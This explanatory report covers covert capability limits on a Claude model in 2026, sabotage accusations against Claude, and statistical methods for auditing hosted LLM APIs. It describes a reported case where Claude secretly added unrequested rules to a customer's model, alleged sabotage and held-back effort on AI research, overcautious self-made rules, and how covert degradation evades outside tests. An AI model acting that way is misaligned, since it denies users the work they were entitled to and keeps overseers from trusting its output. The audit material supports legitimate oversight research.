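*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage in which Anthropic announced limits on "requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's examples were pipelines that prepare text for a model's first and largest round of training, systems that spread training over many chips, and the design of those chips. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

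Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have met the limits often. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their traffic. If they each sent ten times the average, the limits would affect about 3% of it. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate, because users could not see when the limits applied.

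Anthropic said it imposed the limits because Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit also applies to people who are willing to break those terms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries, against whom banning individual accounts achieves little.

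### How the three methods work

Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of the methods it would use, without specifying which it had already used. All three alter the probabilities that the sampler draws from, but not the sampler itself.

**Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives but not the model's weights. If a user asked how to speed up a training run on 2,000 chips, the serving system could add an instruction to give only general advice. This is the most likely of the three methods to leave traces. The added text makes the input longer, which would appear in the usage record if the provider counted that text, and the model might reveal the instruction when asked.

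**A steering vector** changes the numbers inside the network. A network computes its logits in a series of stages called layers, and each layer passes a long list of values to the next. A common way to make a steering vector is to run the network on two contrasting sets of text, such as expert and beginner explanations, and subtract the average internal values for one set from those for the other. While the model is answering, the software adds the result to the values at a chosen layer:

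$$h'=h+\alpha u$$

Here $h$ is the list of internal values, $u$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. For example, if there were only two values, $h=(3,1)$, $u=(-1,2)$ and $\alpha=0.5$ would give the shifted values $h'=(2.5,2)$. Later layers use the shifted values, so many logits change at once. A small $\alpha$ might make an explanation vaguer, while a very large one can make the text incoherent.

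**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of weights that modifies a much larger one. In a popular version called LoRA, the software leaves a large grid of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A provider could train $B$ and $A$ to weaken the model's answers about AI training, and apply them only to requests that a detector had flagged. Users who sent those requests would get answers from a slightly different model under the same name.

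Any of these methods can leave the user with a fluent but less useful answer, without an error or a refusal, and the user may blame the difficulty of the problem. Comparing Fable 5's answers with those of Mythos 5, which has the same weights, might have exposed the difference, but Anthropic had given only a small group of vetted partners access to Mythos 5.

The limits could also have misled a researcher who tested Fable 5 on 9 June to find out how much publicly available models speed up AI development. Because the limits did not trigger a fallback, the responses would still have named Fable 5 as the model, and the researcher could have underestimated what it can do without the limits.

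### The safeguards that users could see

In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for three other areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. When one of these classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it instead, and the user would be told.

Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers broad. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless work. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.03% for the hidden limits, because one session can contain many requests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

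In the launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss each of Fable 5's new safeguards, but it covered only the three visible ones and referred readers to the system card for its "wider suite of safeguards". It also wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. The hidden limits did not cause a fallback, so a session in which they weakened the model's output would have counted towards that 95%.

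People can also challenge a safeguard they can see. Anthropic planned programmes to give vetted cybersecurity and biology researchers access with the relevant safeguards removed. The launch post described no similar programme for AI development, and users who did not know a limit had affected them would have had no reason to ask for an exemption.

After the reversal, Anthropic added frontier AI development to the subjects its visible classifiers cover. The table shows what happens when one of these classifiers flags a request, according to Anthropic's revised system card.

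| Where the request is made | What happens | What the user or developer is told |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers (Opus 4.8 at release) | The app names the model that handled the request |
| Messages API, Anthropic's interface for developers, by default | Anthropic blocks the request | The response gives a category for the refusal |
| Messages API with server-side fallback turned on | A designated second model answers | The response records the fallback |
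| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the user cannot turn this off | The system records a session event |

The API reports a refusal or a fallback to the developer, but it cannot notify the people who use the developer's product. They find out only if the developer tells them.

### The case against the hidden limits

Anthropic published the policy on the day of release but did not tell users whether it had affected a particular answer. Much of the anger was about this secrecy, but some critics also objected to the purpose of the limits.

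In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made the fullest argument against the secrecy. Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, even frustrating ones, but called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier for AI research, as it had for cybersecurity and biology, since the different treatment made the limits look like a way to protect Anthropic's lead.

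Slowing competitors could serve both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, so the company's stated concern about other developers does not establish its motive. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic had both motives and considered both legitimate.

Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). According to Mowshowitz, Ball later credited Anthropic with correcting the mistake quickly and considered its other safeguards crude but basically necessary.

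Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding back everyone else. Making the limits visible does not answer this objection, because a company that is clearly refused still cannot use Fable 5 for the blocked work, while Anthropic can use the underlying model. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether, and thought Anthropic's argument about AI speeding up its own development still sounded like science fiction.

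Some criticism went beyond what Anthropic had announced. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" when helping with AI for Alzheimer's disease. The examples in the system card concerned the infrastructure for building frontier models, not medical uses of AI, but users could not confirm that the hidden limits were as narrow as Anthropic intended. Medical researchers were also likely to encounter the separate biology classifier, which was visible but very broad.

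### The reversal

On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it would make the limits visible. It apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, includes a fuller explanation from Anthropic's ClaudeDevs account. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because people can probe visible ones, so visible limits take longer to build well. It had also expected hidden limits to affect fewer harmless requests, and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might now see more false positives.

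Mowshowitz accepted this explanation but argued that the calculation left out the harm caused by suspicion. Even if the hidden limits affected only 0.03% of requests, people might worry about a much larger share, hypothetically 3%, and might suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. A visible safeguard that triggered ten times as often would do less harm, because affected users would know what had happened and would still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

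Mowshowitz also thought some critics were holding Anthropic to a standard that no company meets. Every developer trains its models to hold back on some subjects, and users cannot see exactly where that training has changed an answer. The comparison is fair with respect to visibility, but the June limits had a different purpose, which was to make an answer less effective while still presenting it as help. They also applied only to selected requests, so two people using the same model could get different levels of help without knowing it.

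Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Developers had complained earlier in the year that the company's quiet changes to Claude Code, its coding tool, made the tool worse.

According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, almost immediately after their release, following a US government export-control directive. It later restored access.

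In the revised system card's list of changes, Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier version of the safeguards existed. The section on the new safeguards no longer names the three hidden methods, so readers need the quotations published in June to know what they were. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running with the first version, meaning how well their behaviour matches their developer's intentions. The footnote was in a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. The hidden limits would have complicated that assessment, because a tester who saw poor work on a competitor's project would have had to determine whether the model or the safeguards caused it.

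### Signs of distress in the model

The revised card still describes two concerns about how the first safeguards might affect the model's welfare, meaning any morally important experiences or preferences it might have. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed instances of Mythos 5. It compares these failures to "answer thrashing", in which an earlier model repeatedly produced an answer other than the one it was trying to give.

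Anthropic then tracked apparent distress while developing the safeguards, by looking for outward signs and by using probes that scored the model's internal values for distress. The version of the safeguards it launched did not increase apparent distress.

The second concern was whether the safeguards went against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic reports that the central ones had been resolved by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still had some objections, which the card does not describe.

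These findings are difficult to assess because the section gives no distress scores, number of interviews or description of the prototypes. Probes and outward signs also cannot establish whether a model feels anything. Whether or not it does, the reasoning failures show that trying to reduce a model's abilities while it is running can disrupt its reasoning in ways the developer did not intend. Anthropic does not say which of the three methods caused these failures.

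### Accusations of sabotage in November

In late November, less than three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, users again voiced the suspicion that Mowshowitz had described in June. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had previously done contract work for Anthropic, claimed that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people used them for AI research. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that Schirano had built a tool called "DoNotSabotage" to send such work to competing models. Schirano said Claude admitted to mistakes when confronted but did not explain them. A Reddit user was certain Anthropic had designed Claude to refuse to build anything that might compete with it.

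Other complaints had little to do with AI research. Jake Kozloski, the head of the dating company Keeper.AI, said that Claude had secretly added rules that made the company's attraction model ignore users' stated preferences about skin colour. He also accused Claude of deliberately damaging a model that estimated people's IQ. In logs the company published, Claude appeared to interfere with an engineer's attempt to let users choose matches by race and skin colour, according to ifeng's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

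If that account is correct, Claude changed a customer's product without permission, which is a serious failure whatever one thinks of the feature. It would not be evidence of a plan to slow competing AI developers, because a dating app company does not build frontier models. More likely, Claude applied an ethical rule of its own and failed to tell the engineer.

#### Confessions and audits by other models

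Some of the accusations relied on Claude's answers when users questioned it. Drew Breunig, the founder of the software company Cmpnd, argued that such questioning proves nothing. Models almost always apologise when someone accuses them of a mistake, even if they made a good choice, especially after a long and disappointing session. A model's explanation of its earlier work is also newly generated text and may not accurately describe what produced that work.

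Asking a second AI model to inspect the code is more useful, because it can find faults that a person can then check. But a fault does not show that the first model introduced it on purpose. Long programs often contain errors, and an AI reviewer told to look for sabotage may report ordinary errors as sabotage. Developers can also find it hard to check the reviewer's conclusions, because groups of AI agents can now produce more code and make more decisions than people can review line by line, according to *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

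Stronger evidence would come from comparing error rates on AI research with those on other work of similar difficulty, using reviewers who do not know which model wrote the code. Suppose 10% of ordinary tasks contain a serious error and sabotage raises the rate to 15% for AI research. A tester would need nearly 700 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a few alarming logs cannot show it.

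Xinya Du tried to test the accusation with an experiment. According to Huxiu, after Du corrected the experiment, the gap shrank to 7% and was no longer statistically significant. Claude also wrote about a quarter more code, which does not fit well with it holding back effort. The result does not rule out a small difference, but it gives little support to claims of sabotage at every stage.

#### Anthropic's response

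Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". Arbus said that Claude sometimes makes mistakes that other agents may find, but that this does not make them sabotage, and asked Schirano for more details.

Arbus attributed some of the reported behaviour to overcaution. On long tasks, Claude could create a rule for itself and then follow it too rigidly. This could explain a case like Kozloski's, in which Claude appeared to follow a rule the customer had not requested. It is less convincing as an explanation for every complaint, and affected users would still want to know why Claude had not told them about the rule.

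Arbus also said that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when serving its models, and that some critics were relying on an outdated system card. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had removed the undisclosed safeguards from the original Fable 5 in June. Huxiu similarly reports that they were in place only for the model's first two days.

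The denial is consistent with what is publicly known, but users cannot verify it from the answers they receive. The June limits were designed to go unnoticed, so the lack of a notice in November does not rule out such limits. Breunig, who had dismissed the confessions as evidence, also said that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI.

### Research limits in Fable 5.2

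Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research and disclosed this. ifeng reports that Breunig cited Anthropic's acknowledgement that it had restricted progress in the research skills most likely to directly speed up AI development. Huxiu adds that Anthropic held those skills to the level of Claude Opus 5.5. Arbus confirmed the limit but said it reduced the model's capability and did not secretly sabotage users' work.

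Arbus's comments indicate that this limit came from training. He said that overcaution was not specific to machine-learning research and that Anthropic had also seen it in models without "these training changes", including one from the Opus line. If so, the changes cannot be the only cause of overcaution, though they could still make it worse in Fable 5.2.

A limit introduced through training makes the model itself less capable at a task, whereas the hidden limits in June relied on the serving system to recognise a request and weaken the answer. With a trained limit, there is therefore no point at which an app could notify the user. Someone who has not read about the limit may see only a disappointing answer.

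Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. If the limit is in their shared weights, both will have it, and testing one against the other will not reveal it.

A model can also fail at research even when no external limit acts on the request. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A developer who saw this might suspect a hidden safeguard, but a tendency to give up early would produce the same result.

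Comparing Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 could help separate these explanations. If Huxiu's description is correct, the two models should perform similarly on the restricted research skills, even if Fable 5.2 is stronger at other work. If Fable 5.2 performed much worse than Opus 5.5 on those skills, the disclosed limit alone would not explain the gap. The tester would then have to check whether the model was quitting early or following rules it had made up, or whether the serving system was intervening in some other way.

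## Testing commercial APIs from outside

A user can learn little from one disappointing answer, but a tester can collect hundreds of answers from an API and compare them with answers from a trusted source. That source can be a copy of the model on the tester's own hardware if the developer has published the weights, or the developer's official API if the tester suspects a reseller. *From Models to Services*, a 2026 survey of security for hosted models, points out that a customer testing a closed model can only compare the API with its own past answers. The survey also finds only one defence that customers can use against a dishonest provider without the provider's help, a statistical method called Model Equality Testing.

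### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same probability distribution.

This requires a measure of how similar two answers are, which statisticians call a kernel. The most effective one in the paper counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

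$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and each term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The test then compares the similarity within each set of answers with the similarity between the sets:

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

$P$ and $Q$ stand for the reference and the API, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs of answers, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose each answer is a single token. The reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the API gives them 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Two reference answers match 51% of the time and two API answers match 42% of the time, but a reference answer matches an API answer only 30% of the time. The discrepancy is 0.51 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.33. It would be zero if the reference and the API had identical probabilities.

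Two sets of samples differ a little by chance even when they come from the same model. To allow for this, the tester can mix the API and reference samples, split them at random into two new sets many times, and recalculate the discrepancy for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the one between the original sets, the tester concludes that the API and the reference differ.

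Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. Some involved quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and others added a watermark. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would typically detect a real change about three times in four. When a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, the test also detected this from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

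The kernel can miss differences between models because it compares each character position separately. If one model writes "red car" or "tan van" equally often, and another writes "red van" or "tan car" equally often, the discrepancy is zero although the models never give the same answer. The kernel can also exaggerate trivial differences. In a later study, one provider's API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and made the test report a difference every time. After the researchers restored the space, the test reported a difference only 21% of the time.

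### What the first audit found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model on a particular company's API. They covered nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. The researchers accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Eleven endpoints failed, including four from Perplexity, one for each model, and three from Amazon.

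Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Its answers were also less varied than the reference copy's, which could result from a lower temperature or another sampling setting as well as from altered weights. The test cannot distinguish these causes, so a failure is not evidence of dishonesty. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could change the probabilities.

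An individual customer can afford the test, which cost at most $0.93 per task on the most expensive endpoint. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded the company, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

### Detecting smaller changes at lower cost

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a provider substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied 20% of the answers. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version, a much worse result than in the test's original study.

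Other simple checks also failed. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished full-precision models from quantised ones with about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family but not its size or precision. Benchmark scores barely differed between versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% with 8-bit weights.

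The rank-based test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, uses one API answer to each of 100 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, the tester also generates 100 answers on a trusted copy of the model. The copy scores all 101 answers by how unexpected it finds their tokens, and the software works out where the API's answer ranks:

$$r=\frac{\text{reference answers with lower scores}+U\times\text{ties}}{100}$$

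$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 80 of the 100 reference answers score lower than the API's answer and none ties with it, $r$ is 0.8. When the two models are the same, every value of $r$ is equally likely, so about 10 of the 100 prompts should give an $r$ above 0.9. If 30 do, the API's answers are too surprising to have come from the reference model.

Sending each prompt once also makes an audit look like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider is less likely to recognise it and answer it with the genuine model. The rank-based test detected 4-bit quantisation better than Model Equality Testing on all three models in the main comparison, though only slightly on one of them. Neither method reliably detected 8-bit quantisation. Hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits change the answers far more, and both methods were much better at detecting them.

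*DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive test for models with published weights. The tester requests an answer at temperature 0, which removes the random draw, and replays it on a trusted copy to see where the copy would have chosen different tokens. The test distinguished a 4-bit quantised model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An exact match is unlikely, however. When Cai and colleagues tried 100 prompts without random sampling, the answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from the team's own copies of the models, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

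#### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities behind each token, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to check whether an API has changed since an earlier date. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods:

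$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Random splits again show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

One letter is enough because most changes to a model's weights affect its probabilities everywhere. In tests on five open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. LoRA, which changes the weights far less, was harder to detect. After one step on a small model, the total change was about 3,000 times smaller with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

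The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. None of this establishes what changed, because new hardware or software can shift log probabilities even if the model stays the same.

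#### Using ties when only text is available

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that achieves nearly the same sensitivity without log probabilities. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability.

Low temperatures make such ties extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose a change raises the logit of one of two tied tokens by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, dividing by the temperature turns the gap of 0.01 into a gap of 10, and the probability rises to 99.995%.

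To find ties, the software sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It samples these prompts 50 times to establish a baseline, then later sends five of them three times each. If a prompt still has a two-way tie, its three answers will all agree by chance one time in four. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000, so such a result strongly suggests that something has changed.

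The method monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. This public record makes the evidence stronger than that of the log-probability study.

In a separate search, B3IT found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints. It failed on two others because the API hid the model's reasoning, including the first token the model produced. The method also needs a low temperature, and Claude Fable 5 runs only at a temperature of 1.0 on Amazon's platform, so the method would lose most of its sensitivity there.

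#### What each test needs

| Test | Comparison | What the API must provide | Reported cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Reference copy or earlier answers | Text | Under $1 per task in the 2024 audit | Most complete model swaps; results on quantisation vary |
| Rank-based test | Trusted copy | Text | 100 API answers and 10,000 from the copy | 4-bit quantisation in some models; 8-bit rarely |
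| Token-DiFR, the test in *DiFR* | Trusted copy | Text at temperature 0, or with a shared random seed | About 300 tokens | 4-bit quantisation almost always |
| Log-probability tracking | Earlier answers | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling | A single step of ordinary fine-tuning |
| B3IT | Earlier answers | Text at a very low temperature | $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring | Nearly as much as log-probability tracking |

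At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling for Model Equality Testing would cost $146 a year, about 1,000 times as much as log-probability tracking.

Resellers are easier to check than the original provider because their output can be compared with the official API's. In *KBF* (2026), a test of this kind caught all 155 model substitutions the researchers tried across 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing, among other methods, to audit unofficial "shadow" APIs. One API's answers for the models it sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample. These audits also treat the official API as the standard, so they cannot reveal changes that OpenAI or Anthropic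 makes to its own model.

### What testers lose when a provider hides log probabilities

A written answer shows which token the sampler drew but not how likely that token was. Suppose a provider raises a token's probability from 50% to 52%. Using text alone, a tester would need about 9,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the API returned log probabilities, the tester would see the token's value rise from −0.69 to −0.65, and a handful of requests might be enough if that value normally varied little between requests.

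In the log-probability study, only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 log-probabilities per token, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock platform returned none.

Providers have a legitimate reason for caution, because researchers have used such data to work out proprietary details of closed models, including the size of their internal layers. Several providers restricted related features after this research appeared. Restrictions can also block audits they weren't aimed at. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there but not on OpenAI's own API.

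A test for steering also needs log probabilities recorded after the software steers the logits, because earlier ones describe the unsteered model. Log probabilities can't reveal a classifier that withholds the finished answer.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving system made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes what went wrong and when, so the episode shows how well users and the company's own evaluations detect a confirmed change. The table gives details from the postmortem.

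| Fault | Effect | Models affected | Started | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Tokens that should be rare sometimes became likely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August), and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
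| Top-k error | The software that selects the most probable tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The top-k error had the same immediate effect as deliberately blocking a token. It came and went depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

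The routing error is the only fault for which Anthropic gave the share of requests affected. The share was about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and rose after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it balanced traffic between servers. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their later messages were likely to go there too, so the error affected some users more than others. On Amazon Bedrock the share never exceeded 0.18%, so someone testing Sonnet 4 there would probably have found nothing wrong.

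Anthropic fixed the routing 30 days after the error began. The other two faults lasted about three to 18 days, depending on the model. Complaints increased on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

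Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a model writes one wrong token but then corrects itself and reaches the right answer, a benchmark that checks only the answer records a success, even though the user still sees the error. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the faults.

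Users noticed the problem but had trouble explaining it. The Decoder reported that some speculated Anthropic was limiting Claude to save capacity or had quietly changed the model. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand and that the faults were entirely accidental. An outsider could not have confirmed Anthropic's account from Claude's answers, but the technical detail in the postmortem makes it credible.

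The routing error would also have been hard to detect from outside. Sonnet 4's weights were not public, so a tester would have needed answers from before 5 August for comparison. At its peak, the error affected less than 20% of requests, and Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when 20% of requests were affected. They tested quantised models, so their result is only a rough guide to a different kind of fault.

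Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test. Neither the company's own use of the tool nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems users had reported. The changes did not affect the API, so testing the API would not have detected them.

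### Why random prompts miss narrow interventions

The most sensitive tests work because a change to a model's weights usually affects its answer to any prompt, even "x". An intervention that applies only to certain requests is different. Zhu and colleagues describe the general case as

$$P_{\text{served}}(y\mid x)=\big(1-q(x)\big)\,P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+q(x)\,P_{\text{alt}}(y\mid x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the chance that prompt $x$ gets the altered treatment. It could be zero for almost everything people ask and close to 1 for one subject. A test that sends "x" every hour for a year would learn nothing about that subject.

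Anthropic estimated that its original hidden limits on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If each of $n$ randomly chosen requests independently has that chance of being affected, the probability that a sample includes at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0003)^n$$

For 1,000 requests this is about 26%, and for 10,000 it is about 95%. These are high estimates because they depend on the tester's prompts resembling Anthropic's real traffic. Most of the affected requests would have come from a few organisations, and a standard set of test questions might contain no affected prompts.

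Including one affected prompt also proves nothing. The affected answer might be a little vague, but it would be unlabeled among thousands of others, some of them vague by chance. In a sample of 10,000, about three answers would be affected. If all three went from right to wrong, the overall score would fall by 0.03 percentage points, well below the 0.4-point standard error of an 80% score on that many questions. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a way for providers to prove what they ran, likewise describes substitutions at low rates as undetectable from the visible text alone.

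A tester who suspects that a particular subject is restricted has a much better chance of detecting the limits by asking only about that subject. If the limits applied to every such request and cut the success rate from 80% to 60%, about 80 attempts with the limits and 80 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The attempts without limits are hard to get. Fable 5 had its limits from the day of its release, so there were no earlier, unrestricted answers to compare with, and its weights were not public. The tester could use questions on another subject for comparison, but would have to show that they were equally hard.

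### Why detecting a change does not identify its cause

A tester who overcomes all these problems could show beyond doubt that an API's answers favour one product or are unusually weak on one subject. Camargo proves that the tester still could not tell from the answers alone whether the model or the software around it is responsible.

The proof begins with a model that gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$, and with any other set of probabilities, $Q(v)$, that a provider might want to serve. The only condition is that $Q$ gives no probability to a token the model could never produce. The provider can then add this amount to each token's logit:

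$$\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

Adding a number to a logit multiplies the token's probability by e to the power of that number, before rescaling. Here the multiplier is $Q(v)/P(v)$, so the result is

$$P(v)\times\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}=Q(v)$$

The values of $Q$ add up to one, so they need no rescaling. If $Q$ is zero for a token, the provider blocks that token.

Sampled answers alone cannot distinguish a steered model from one trained to produce the same probabilities. For example, the provider of the model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 can change them to 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 by adding about −1.20, 0.20 and 1.71 to their respective logits. A second company's model could learn those same probabilities in training and be served without steering. Users of both models would see C half the time, and a million more answers would give more precise estimates of the probabilities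 but would not distinguish the companies. The same is true of whole answers, because the provider can repeat the calculation at every token.

The proof is short and correct, but it shows only that exact imitation is possible, not how likely it is. To imitate another model exactly, the provider would need to know that model's probabilities in every context, which in practice might mean running it. Camargo's paper is conceptual and reports no actual misconduct. Its practical lesson is that an auditor who finds a biased answer can attribute it only to the service as a whole. The same applies to the complaints about Claude in November 2026. Even a well-designed experiment showing that it performed worse on AI research could not have distinguished a limit introduced in training from one applied while serving requests.

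To go further, a tester needs information other than the text:

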